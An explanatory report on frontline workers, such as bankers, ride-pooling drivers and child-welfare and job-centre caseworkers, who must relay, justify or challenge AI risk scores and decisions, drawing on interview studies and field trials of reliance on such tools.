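# Designing AI Outputs for Staff Who Must Explain Them to the People Affected

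## The staff who stand between an AI system and the people it affects

Organisations use AI systems to score or decide cases about people, such as loan applications, benefit claims, medical scans and job seekers' prospects. The person affected often never deals with the system. Instead, a bank employee, caseworker or nurse receives the output, passes it on and answers their questions. An intermediary is anyone who stands between an AI output and the person it affects, whether they work for the institution making the decision or help the person affected. Frontline staff are intermediaries who work for the institution and deal directly with the public.

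For example, when an automated underwriting system (software that approves or refuses credit) turns down a loan application at a bank branch, the customer may ask the employee across the desk why. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who use AI systems in finance, healthcare and management. A 21-year-old banker told them that customers are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two clients who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could offer the second only an apology.

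### Street-level bureaucracy

The standard account of jobs like these comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over how general rules apply to particular cases. Lipsky argued that these workers make policy as well as carrying it out. For example, police officers decide whom to arrest and whose behaviour to overlook, and together those decisions form the policy that residents live under in practice.

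Tighter rules do not remove this power and can add to it. Welfare regulations in Lipsky's day were so extensive and changed so often that staff could apply them only selectively. He gave three reasons why discretion persists. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to a set format. Workers often need to respond to the human side of a case, as when a judge fits a sentence to the circumstances of an offence. Discretion also supports workers' self-esteem and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them.

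Working conditions shape how staff use their discretion. Resources are chronically short, and demand grows to meet supply. Goals are vague or in conflict, performance is hard to measure, and most clients cannot go elsewhere. Lipsky described legal-aid lawyers who were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but were actively working on about a dozen cases, and a court that dealt with 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less each. Staff cope by taking shortcuts and sorting people into types. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, shows that these pressures still exist in American state and local offices, where understaffing drives people to resign, which leaves more vacancies, and where officials hope that AI will fill the gap.

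Staff can use their discretion to help clients or harm them. To integrate its housing projects racially, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule in 1968 that took the choice of project away from staff. Employees who wanted to keep favouring elderly white tenants told them how to get their applications treated as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. In New York, a law imposed life imprisonment on methadone patients who occasionally sold a dose, but a district attorney charged them with lesser crimes instead. Software that narrows staff discretion is likely to reduce both harmful and helpful departures from the rules.

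### What changes when software scores or decides the case

Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, applied Lipsky's idea to software. A street-level algorithm deals directly with people and makes decisions about them, filling the gap between a general policy and a particular case. The paper's central claim is that a human official can reconsider a rule's purpose before deciding an unfamiliar case, whereas an algorithm can adjust only after the decision, if anyone corrects it. Until then, it applies the boundary set by its designers and training data.

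Alkhatib and Bernstein's clearest example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008, the company allowed photographs of breastfeeding. Its moderators then met pictures in which the baby was not feeding, or the child was much older, and had to work out what the exception covered as each kind of picture arrived. A trained nudity detector just sorts such a photograph by its resemblance to past ones. YouTube's classifier made a similar error when it labelled videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit and cut off their advertising income. Some of these videos earned money normally once their creators removed "transgender" from the title. Alkhatib and Bernstein doubt that more training data would solve the problem, because the cases that go wrong are often new or rare combinations of circumstances. They recommend better appeals, including showing people the past cases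 that the system treated as similar to theirs, so that people can argue where the resemblance fails.

The argument fits classifiers best. A language model can take in a written account of circumstances that no designer turned into a data field. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) expect officials to exercise better-informed discretion when they can question such a model and refine its answers. Their argument is conceptual, supported by a few illustrative cases. Being able to take an unusual circumstance into account also doesn't give anyone the authority to make an exception to a rule because of it.

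Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, object to the analogy for a different reason. They argue that YouTube and Twitter have no democratic accountability or legal duty of equal treatment, and are not bureaucracies as the sociologist Max Weber used the term, which was for public administration. Strictly, a bank is not a bureaucracy in that sense either. They studied Danish job placement instead. In October 2019 they held a workshop with 35 to 40 caseworkers, nine or ten of whom had worked in job centres. The groups discussed an invented client, a 40-year-old with two children, IT training, arthritis and early signs of depression. Each caseworker then voted on whether an algorithm should make, advise on or have no part in each of four decisions in the case.

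| Decision | Algorithm may decide | Algorithm may advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical records | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Begin with a gentle "soft start" internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move the client to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Requesting medical records looked like a simple decision, and nobody voted to keep algorithms out of it. Interviews with job-centre caseworkers suggested it was harder than it looked. One had recently met a client who was about to leave a psychiatric hospital, and in such cases doctors may still be working out the diagnosis. Clients can also take a request for records as a sign of distrust or a show of power, which damages the cooperation that the caseworker depends on. Deciding when to ask could therefore matter as much as deciding whether to ask.

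Another interviewee had a client who had abused cannabis for years. Danish rules allow a person's job-search duties to be suspended for conditions such as depression, but not for cannabis abuse. The caseworker registered her as on sick leave anyway so that she could start treatment. She expected that the client would otherwise either stay away from rehabilitation or miss appointments at the job centre and be sanctioned. An algorithm that applied the written rule would not have suspended the client's duties.

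The caseworkers mostly wanted AI to back them up. Medical assessments cost money and need a manager's approval, so advice from a system would strengthen a caseworker's request for one. One caseworker imagined telling a client that most people in the same situation had benefited from a given programme. This use is legitimate if the claim is true and fits the client, but it also gives a wrong recommendation more authority with someone poorly placed to question it. Some caseworkers feared losing their skill, and one compared this to trying to find the way around Copenhagen without GPS.

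The votes were about hypothetical tools, and Flügge and colleagues interpret them cautiously because caseworkers' answers changed once they talked about real clients. A real tool, a national algorithm, predicted which newly unemployed people were at risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers struggled to understand its predictions and what they were for.

Goldsmith and Yang conclude from the wider literature that AI shifts discretion within an institution more than it removes it. Some goes to whoever enters the data, and some to the managers who choose the system. This shift can go badly, as in a case Shorey recounts from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Indiana replaced caseworkers' in-person interviews for Medicaid and food assistance with online forms and a call centre. The new employees were too inexperienced to judge complex cases, and denials rose by 50 percent. The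 remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left.

### Three kinds of intermediary

Some staff use AI advice to make decisions. The doctors Lee and colleagues interviewed use software that flags a possible bleed on a scan or suggests a diagnosis, but they make the final decision and are responsible for it. Such staff need an output that helps them check their own judgment.

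Other staff, such as the bankers, deliver a decision that the AI system made. Lee and colleagues describe the bankers as explainers-of-record, workers who must answer to the affected person for the system's decision. They need material that makes sense to the customer.

Staff whose role is to decide can end up mostly delivering the AI system's decision. A recruiting director in the same study said that the AI recommendation was the starting point and that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team. Formally, he makes the decision and the AI system advises him. But if the consequences of rejecting its advice are serious enough, his position is close to the banker's. An organisation that wants to know which kind of staff it has should therefore look at what happens to people who depart from the output.

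Advocates help the affected person. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people seeking land and housing benefits near Chennai and affordable housing around Boston. People needed clear information about a decision, but to contest it they also needed help from charity workers, case managers, lawyers and their own communities. According to Harvard CRCS's summary, *Contestability on the Margins*, these helpers made people feel safer about objecting and showed them how to build an effective appeal. Neither setting used an algorithm, so the findings apply to AI only by analogy. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) developed an interface to help social counsellors understand and contest the results of an AI system for detecting welfare fraud.

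### Relay, justify, challenge

Intermediaries have three tasks: to relay an output accurately, to justify it with reasons, and to challenge it when it seems wrong. An output can help with one of these tasks and be useless for another.

An AI system might refuse a customer's loan application with the message that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses this kind of sentence to illustrate a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. The banker can relay it quickly, and the customer knows what to aim for next time.

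Suppose that the bank's record leaves out $6,000 that she earns from a second job. The message is still true of the system, but it doesn't include the income figure that the system used. Neither she nor the banker therefore has reason to look for the missing wages, and she may spend a year trying to earn money that she already earns. Huang and Grote find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. They distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which concerns overturning a past one. Karusala and colleagues point out that research on recourse assumes that the decision was correct and leaves it to the person to reapply. The message also justifies the decision poorly, because it gives no reason for drawing the line at that income. Printing the recorded income beside the message would allow her or the banker to notice the missing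 wages, but it would not explain why the line was drawn there.

### Four forms of output

The same refusal could reach the banker in other forms. One is a risk score, such as an estimated 31 percent chance that the customer will default. The score is based on patterns among past borrowers, and the bank chooses the level above which it refuses. The score doesn't include reasons, and two customers can have the same score for different reasons.

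A feature-importance list ranks the inputs by how much each contributed to the result. Debt relative to income might come first, followed by a short time in the present job. The list shows the banker where to look, but not how much an input would have to change to alter the result. An input can also rank high without being a reason that anyone at the bank would want to defend.

A counterfactual explanation does give an amount. To produce one, an algorithm typically searches for the smallest change to the application that would get a different result. The designers choose how to measure the size of a change, so under another design the same customer might have received advice to pay off a credit card.

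A language model's written rationale gives reasons in ordinary prose, such as that the customer's debts are high for her income and that she changed jobs in March. It is the easiest of the four for staff to repeat to a customer. However, a model can write one without access to the calculation behind the score, so the reasons may be sensible but not the ones that produced the refusal. An explanation is faithful when the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision.

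### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Overreliance means following incorrect AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance means doing neither. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition based on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

If a system's advice is right in three cases out of four, a caseworker who accepts all of it will be right 75 percent of the time but will also follow every piece of wrong advice. The rate of agreement doesn't show whether the caseworker can tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with advice of that accuracy, therefore counts correct acceptances and correct rejections separately.

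*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) divides the outcomes further, by what the person thought before seeing the advice. Someone who starts out right and receives wrong advice can keep their answer or switch to the wrong one, which is overreliance. Someone who starts out wrong and receives right advice can correct their answer or stay wrong. Sorting cases this way requires a record of the person's first judgment, which researchers can collect in a laboratory but busy offices seldom keep. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two simpler measures, the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the AI's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards the AI's answer. Neither measure alone shows whether they should have changed their answer.

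These definitions suit staff who decide with AI advice. A banker delivering a refusal has no decision of her own to change, so the closest she can come to overreliance is repeating a wrong refusal without objecting. The definitions also assume that somebody knows the right answer. A court can check whether a defendant on bail turned up, but Flügge and colleagues note that in job placement it is much harder to establish whether an internship was a success or whether sick leave was the right choice. If an algorithm had advised against sick leave for the woman starting cannabis treatment and her caseworker had refused to follow it, it would be hard to prove whether the refusal was underreliance or good judgment.

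## Explaining decisions that staff did not make

Doctors can overrule an AI system's reading of a scan, but bankers have to explain refusals that they can seldom change. Lee and colleagues chose their interviewees to bring out such contrasts. Six were doctors, five worked in banks and five worked in what the study calls management, a group that includes two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director and a supply chain analyst. Each was interviewed for about an hour and a half at their workplace, where they also demonstrated the system. The researchers then examined who issued the decision in each case, who could influence it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong. They concluded that AI played one of three roles: assistant, arbiter or manager. Workers wanted explanations in all three, but for different purposes.

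### What an explanation is for

The doctors used the software as an assistant and wanted help checking its output. One radiologist wanted a warning when the thickness or angle of a scan's slices made the software worse at finding a bleed. Several participants wanted to see which alternatives the system had considered, because they care about avoiding dangerous mistakes as well as finding the most likely answer. Experts preferred a short signal and trainees needed reasoning they could learn from, but the systems gave everyone the same output.

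Software used as a manager assigned shifts and tasks, or made recommendations that employers expected staff to follow. One crew member wanted to know why the same colleague was "always, always at the bar". He suspected that the system favoured faster workers but had no way to find out. An explanation of a single shift wouldn't have answered his question, which was about a pattern across many shifts. He also missed dealing with managers and other workers, the people he would once have asked.

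In the banks the system was an arbiter, and staff wanted explanations that they could pass on to customers.

### Refusals that bank staff could neither see into nor change

*The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024) describes how staff collected a customer's financial details, typed them into the underwriting systems and received a definite answer, with few or no warnings about risk. A warning might say only "multiple high-risk factors". The loan officer who had apologised to one of two similar clients said that part of his job was now to educate people, which was hard when the system's answer was just "no" or "refer with caution". A branch manager accepted that the system did his staff's old work much faster and in larger quantities, but said it "leaves us in the dark".

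Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for situations in which a worker answers for outcomes that the AI system has the power to decide. Authority here means issuing the decision, and accountability means having to justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences.

This definition of accountability is broad because it includes having to explain a refusal, which is a lighter burden than being punished for it. The bankers in the study talk about difficult conversations rather than discipline. The asymmetry is not unique to AI, since branch staff could also have to pass on a decision from head office. But automation makes it harder for these bankers because they used to apply their own expertise to loan applications and have lost that power. They also cannot ask for the reasons when an underwriting system returns only a verdict, as they could by calling a human underwriter.

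The explainers-of-record were fairly specific about what would help. After each interview, they spent about an hour designing explanations for their own systems, using a deck of cards that showed different kinds of content and presentation. The loan officer wanted the factors behind a decision in figures he used every day, such as the customer's credit score and debt-to-income ratio. He also wanted saving strategies and other loan options.

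Bank staff also wanted to know what would change the result. The 21-year-old banker asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?" The loan officer designed a test function that would let him change an input and see the effect, such as whether he could increase the loan amount and still qualify for an inspection waiver. This would give him more than a single counterfactual explanation chosen by the software, because he could test changes his client was able to make. A lender might still hesitate to provide it, since staff could also use it to find out how to get a weak application approved.

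Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical-insurance event or a natural disaster. Their experience suggested that the system's decisions didn't fully reflect these circumstances. They wanted to record this information, but the software gave them few ways to add it or change the result.

A list of factors or a test function would help a banker explain a refusal, but if the refusal is wrong, these tools would mainly help her defend a mistake. Recording an applicant's medical bankruptcy could lead to a different decision, but only if someone with the authority to change the result reads the record. Banks would therefore need to design a way to override decisions as well as the wording of outputs.

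Only five people in the study worked in finance, and each AI role corresponded largely to one industry. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the bankers' needs come from having an AI arbiter or from working in a bank. They didn't interview customers, so the study didn't test whether a debt-to-income ratio would satisfy someone who had just lost a mortgage. The 2024 and 2026 papers draw on the same sessions with the same people, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The interviews therefore took place before mid-2024, and newer systems may give staff more information for explaining decisions.

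### Reasons made up on the spot

The loan officer told his client that he didn't know why the system had refused him. Other intermediaries who don't know the reason give explanations of their own. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a ride-pooling service that Hyundai Motor Group runs in South Korea. Several passengers share each vehicle. An automated system matches them, plans the route, orders the stops and estimates arrival times, and it can change the route during a journey when someone new books. The system is designed to be efficient for the passengers as a group, so a detour that makes sense for the group may make one of them late for work.

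The system's designers intended these detours, but the driver has to deal with a passenger who expected something else. Sohn and colleagues identify four ways drivers handle this, none of which is in their job description.

Drivers begin by judging how badly passengers will take each change. They expect a long delay to cause more complaints than a small change of route. One said that when a detour appeared on his screen, he started watching the passenger's reaction in the rear-view mirror.

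Staff also deal with people's frustration. One driver said that when the estimated arrival time slips and a passenger gets annoyed, "I apologize like I'm the one who's late." He felt he had to, because otherwise passengers would delete the app and never come back.

Some drivers change how they carry out the system's decision. They take shortcuts, or let people out near the designated stop instead of at it. One admitted to speeding when delays had built up.

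Drivers also have to explain the system's decisions to passengers, who ask why the vehicle has turned off the expected road. Drivers have had little training in how the system decides and have little access to its logic, so they make up an explanation from what they can see and what they know of the service. A driver who gives no reason, or an unconvincing one, risks losing the passenger's trust.

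Drivers reported giving passengers explanations that differed in how much the driver could know. One told passengers that the route had changed because another passenger had joined. He could see the new pickup, so this was probably true. Another said that routes get adjusted because the service pools riders, which is true in general but doesn't explain why this vehicle took this route. A third said that the system had set the most efficient route overall. The system is meant to do this, but he couldn't check whether it had done so on that trip.

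Sohn and colleagues warn that the drivers' explanations may differ from the system's actual reasons, but they didn't compare the two, so the study can't show how often this happens. There is good reason to expect that some explanations are false. Drivers need to calm passengers, and a plausible wrong reason does that as well as the right one. Passengers can't tell the difference, so drivers can't learn from their reactions which explanations are true.

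A false reason may do a bus passenger no harm, but a banker who wrongly guesses that debt was the problem could lead a customer to pay down a credit card needlessly. Saying "I don't know" is unhelpful, but it is safer than guessing.

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2021) reports a 31-month study of Dutch police intelligence officers who had to translate an algorithm's crime predictions for police managers. The predictions appeared as coloured squares on a map. When the officers asked why a square had turned red, the data scientists gave them a list of the algorithm's variables, which didn't show which ones mattered for that square. So the officers searched police databases for likely causes and added details such as outdated locks and, sometimes, the names of possible suspects who had been active in the area. Managers found the predictions more useful in this form, although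 one officer said that he still had to guess why a square turned red. The added details may have been accurate, but they made the predictions look better supported than anyone knew them to be, and they could draw police attention to the people named.

### Why the work leaves no trace

Shucle's records contain the system's decisions but not what drivers said about them. A log may show that a vehicle stopped short of the designated place without showing that a passenger had asked to get out there. Someone reading the log would think the driver had disobeyed. When a driver watches a passenger in the mirror, there is no record of it, and the passenger may not notice.

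This work is even harder for the operator to see when it succeeds. If an apology or a good explanation prevents a complaint, the operator has nothing to investigate. It could conclude that passengers are content with the detours and leave the routing unchanged, even though drivers are dealing with the same problem every day. Drivers who speed to make up time also reduce the delays that would otherwise show in the data. Sohn and colleagues argue that the operator therefore loses the chance to learn where its decisions clash with what passengers expect. They would rather companies reconsider how much explaining, discretion and accountability they leave to frontline staff than monitor drivers more closely.

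The evidence for this comes from interviews with drivers that lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers didn't analyse logs or ride along, and for this study they didn't ask passengers what they thought of the explanations. They recruited some drivers through on-site managers, which may have made people less willing to admit to breaking rules, although one still mentioned speeding. Interviews like these are a good way to learn that a practice exists, especially one that no database records, but they can't establish how common it is. Sohn and colleagues also say that findings from a single service don't readily transfer to others.

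### Does the moral crumple zone fit?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a position like that of a driver who apologises for a late arrival he didn't cause. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can end up protecting the technology's reputation by taking the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had limited power to prevent.

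Her examples are well-known accidents. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the reading operators relied on instead was misleading. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and wouldn't rule out charges against the safety driver, who was there to take over in an emergency. It later emerged that Uber's autonomous mode disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

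Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. She doesn't think every automated system has one. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer instead of the technicians. By the time the public heard about it, investigators had already traced the fault over months of inquiry.

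The bankers fit that test poorly. They have little control over the decision and have to answer for it, but there has been no accident and no press coverage. Customers who ask them for reasons aren't necessarily blaming them, and some may well blame the computer.

Staff can encourage the people affected to blame the machine. For *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024) interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in the United States who had worked with self-checkout machines. The machines turned cashiers into monitors who had to catch mistakes and prevent theft, which set them against customers. To avoid conflict, cashiers blamed the machine or gave customers excessive service. The comparison is loose because self-checkout mainly hands the cashier's work to the customer, but the study shows that blame doesn't automatically fall on the nearest employee.

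The Shucle drivers come closer to Elish's idea. Passengers can rate each ride, and the ratings count towards drivers' evaluations, so annoyance at the system's route can end up on a driver's record. The driver who apologised as if he were late protected the app's reputation by taking the blame himself, as Elish says a moral crumple zone does. The difference is that no accident is involved. If the driver who speeds to recover lost time crashed, investigators would find a driver breaking the speed limit and could easily overlook the delays he was trying to make up.

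## What frontline staff do with AI advice, right or wrong

The bankers and drivers had to explain decisions they couldn't change. Caseworkers who screen reports of child abuse get a risk score from an AI system, but they decide whether anyone visits the family, so the value of the score depends on how they use it.

### Colorado caseworkers and a score from 1 to 20

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to review reports of suspected abuse or neglect. They either assign a report for investigation or "screen it out", meaning the agency takes no further action. The county introduced a tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove them from home within two years. The predicted chance of removal was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20.

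*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Most earlier studies of such tools used records of decisions or later interviews with staff, whereas these transcripts show what staff said while they were deciding.

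The tool uses 460 pieces of information from government records, such as a family's earlier contact with child protection, but nothing from the report the team is discussing. Teams reviewed the family's history, read the new report and formed an opinion before they looked up the score.

When the score matched the team's opinion, caseworkers remarked that it sounded about right and went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Mid-range scores frustrated people because a team has only two options, and a score of 12 doesn't support either. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal at each score, which a team could have used to set a cut-off, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

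Scores that contradicted the team got the most attention, but little of the discussion was about whether the team might be wrong. In one meeting, a caseworker guessed 8, learned the score was 15, and stuck with 8 after a brief exchange about the family's history.

Caseworkers explained such disagreements away in several ways. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past. For example, one team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns about substance use. They also guessed that a single factor had raised the score. One team discussing parents who had been sober for two weeks attributed a high score to "the alcohol". Finally, they pointed to facts the tool didn't have, such as a family's existing contact with social workers.

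The complaints about history and missing facts have a sound basis, because the tool leaves out the current report. The remarks about single factors were guesses. The Colorado caseworkers had three hours of training that didn't cover the technical details, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. Some expected the score to reflect parents' criminal records, which the tool didn't use. The caseworkers used their guesses to dismiss the score, while the Dutch police officers who explained red squares on a map made up plausible reasons that made the prediction more persuasive.

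Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had screened out an allegation of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable enough to alert the colleagues handling that case.

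Across all the reports, there was no statistically significant link between scores and decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff who used the score sensibly but relied mainly on the new report could produce the same result. The study also took place soon after the tool was introduced, in meetings that staff knew researchers were recording. It didn't follow the children afterwards, so it can't show whether the teams were right to stick to their own judgement.

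### Better decisions without following the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county, did follow the children. It covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams could look up the score for a randomly chosen group of families, and did so in at least 73 percent of cases. The researchers then used statewide hospital records to see which children came to harm.

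Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). The difference in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was significant (p = 0.046). The evidence for a benefit is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

Yet teams with the tool were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than teams without it. An earlier draft had reported that they were slightly less likely. Grimon and Mills traced that finding to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

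The teams seem to have chosen better in other ways. The children they screened out later came to less harm than those screened out by teams without scores. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the tool. The gains came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team recorded uncertainty in its notes or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes.

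Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a long family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Notes from meetings where teams had the score mentioned siblings, custody and the timing of events slightly more often. This evidence is only suggestive, and the researchers can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well.

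The result complicates the usual definitions of reliance. Suppose a team sees a score of 19, asks what has happened since the last investigation, learns that the danger has passed and screens the case out. A researcher counting agreement would record that the team rejected the advice, though the team may have used it well. The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care, not whether another visit would help, and 30 percent of the children with the highest score had an investigation in the previous year. Calling a prediction "right advice" makes sense only once someone has decided which action it supports.

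### What the hotline staff in Allegheny knew

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a tool of this kind since 2016. In the tool's first years, staff disagreed with its scores about a third of the time, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pulitzer Center. In 2022, researchers who had visited the county's hotline published several studies that help explain why.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff relied less on the AI tool's score when they knew things about a family that the tool didn't take into account. Their reliance also depended on what they believed the tool could do, on pressure from the organisation, and on whether the tool predicted the outcome they cared about.

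*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 blog post by the research group GroupLens, describes a family whose records showed past drug problems. Someone from the agency had visited and found the house clean, the mother sober for a year and the father working. But the father said he had recently started using drugs again. The tool rated the family as high risk, and the social worker decided to investigate. The father's admission gave her a current reason to do so. If he had said he was staying off drugs, the same records could have produced the same high score, but she would have had good grounds not to investigate.

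The full study, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points when staff made the decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had simply followed the scores. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because some of the gap could reflect differences in need. They also found that the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, which were another report or a foster placement within two years. This doesn't show that staff decided badly, because they were trying to achieve something else.

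Some evidence suggests that hotline staff could tell when a score was wrong. Kawakami and colleagues describe an earlier statistical analysis of the same hotline, which found that staff as a group compensated for erroneous scores. Staff were well placed to do this because they had the caller's account, which was not available to the tool.

Newer staff may be less able to judge a case independently of an AI score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Closer agreement doesn't prove overreliance. But hotlines have high staff turnover, so an agency can gradually lose the people who learned to judge cases without a score.

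### Fear of blame

Staff can also respond strongly to a prediction in a way its designers didn't want. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, the public employment service wanted to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment there with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. After a first meeting, caseworkers estimated how long each person would be unemployed. Each caseworker then saw an algorithm's prediction for a random half of their clients.

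Caseworkers put more effort into clients who were predicted to find work quickly, although the service had hoped they would do more to help those predicted to be unemployed for longer. When the algorithm predicted unemployment of 90 days or less, seeing the prediction made caseworkers about six percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within 30 days. These clients found work sooner, and their later earnings were no lower. Clients with long predictions got no extra meetings.

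Arni and Körtner attribute this to caseworkers' fear of blame. If a client is still out of work after eight months, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. A prediction of 60 days gives the supervisor a benchmark, and the caseworker loses the excuse that the case was hard.

In their model, *p* is the predicted number of days and *κ* is the leeway that supervisors allow, so a case looks bad if it lasts longer than *κp*. The caseworker expects the case to last *b* days without extra effort, and effort shortens it by a fraction *e*. To avoid blame, she needs *b*(1 − *e*) ≤ *κp*, so *e* must be at least 1 − *κp*/*b*. Suppose that supervisors allow no leeway (*κ* = 1) and she expects 100 days. She must then shorten the case by 20 percent if the prediction is 80 days, and by 40 percent if it is 60 days. If the prediction is 150 days, she needs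 no extra effort, because the client will probably find work well before then.

A second version of the model allows for luck, so effort helps most when the target is hard but within reach. A caseworker who expects a spell of 300 days and sees a prediction of 60 is likely to miss the target whatever she does. The data also fit this version, since the rise in early meetings was largest, about 13 percentage points, when the caseworker and the algorithm both expected a short spell.

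Caseworkers favored easy clients for early meetings only when they could see a prediction. For clients whose predictions they didn't see, they held no more early meetings with those they expected to find work quickly. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy clients in general, a habit economists call cream-skimming.

The evidence that fear of blame influenced caseworkers is still indirect. The experiment didn't measure what they feared, and the model assumes that supervisors looked at the predictions. A second opinion that confirmed their own might instead have made caseworkers more confident that another meeting would help. Survey evidence that Arni and Körtner cite does show some pressure. Supervisors discussed performance figures informally with 57 percent of caseworkers, and another 23 percent had written targets.

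The predictions were also very poor, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3 percent for the caseworkers' own estimates. Caseworkers resented the extra questionnaire that the algorithm needed, and early on they largely refused to fill it in until supervisors made it almost compulsory. The tool still changed which unemployed people they met.

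Fear of blame can also push staff to follow advice. Arni and Körtner contrast their experiment with Alex Albright's research on bail, in which judges faced less blame for a bad outcome if they had followed an algorithm's recommendation. The recruiting director who had to justify any disagreement with the AI system to his team was under similar pressure. A worker who takes a recommended action can cite the recommendation as a defence, whereas a worker who is given a prediction may have to explain why the case turned out worse than predicted. But staff can treat a prediction as a recommendation even when they have been taught that it isn't one. One of the Colorado teams worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to screen out a report "because of the score".

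### A trial with right and wrong suggestions

In the field, it is often hard to tell whether advice was right when staff received it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing questions with known answers and controlling which advice people saw. The questions covered the rules of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food.

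The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. They are intermediaries and don't work for the agency that decides on applications. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about a described client. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client could, but a younger one without a disability couldn't.

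Gosciak and colleagues randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer questions without help and 94 to answer with a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance using OpenAI's GPT-4o models, choosing the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one for each question. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy for each person at one of ten levels between 53 and 100 percent. It also makes the findings less dependent on how good chatbots were in 2025, when the trial took place.

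Without suggestions, caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 20 to 25 percent they would have got by guessing. Those whose chatbot was 53 to 73 percent accurate scored 57 percent. The score rose to 73 percent with chatbots that were 80 to 93 percent accurate, and to 76 percent with those that were 96 to 100 percent accurate. The typical question took about as long with suggestions (37 seconds) as without them (38 seconds).

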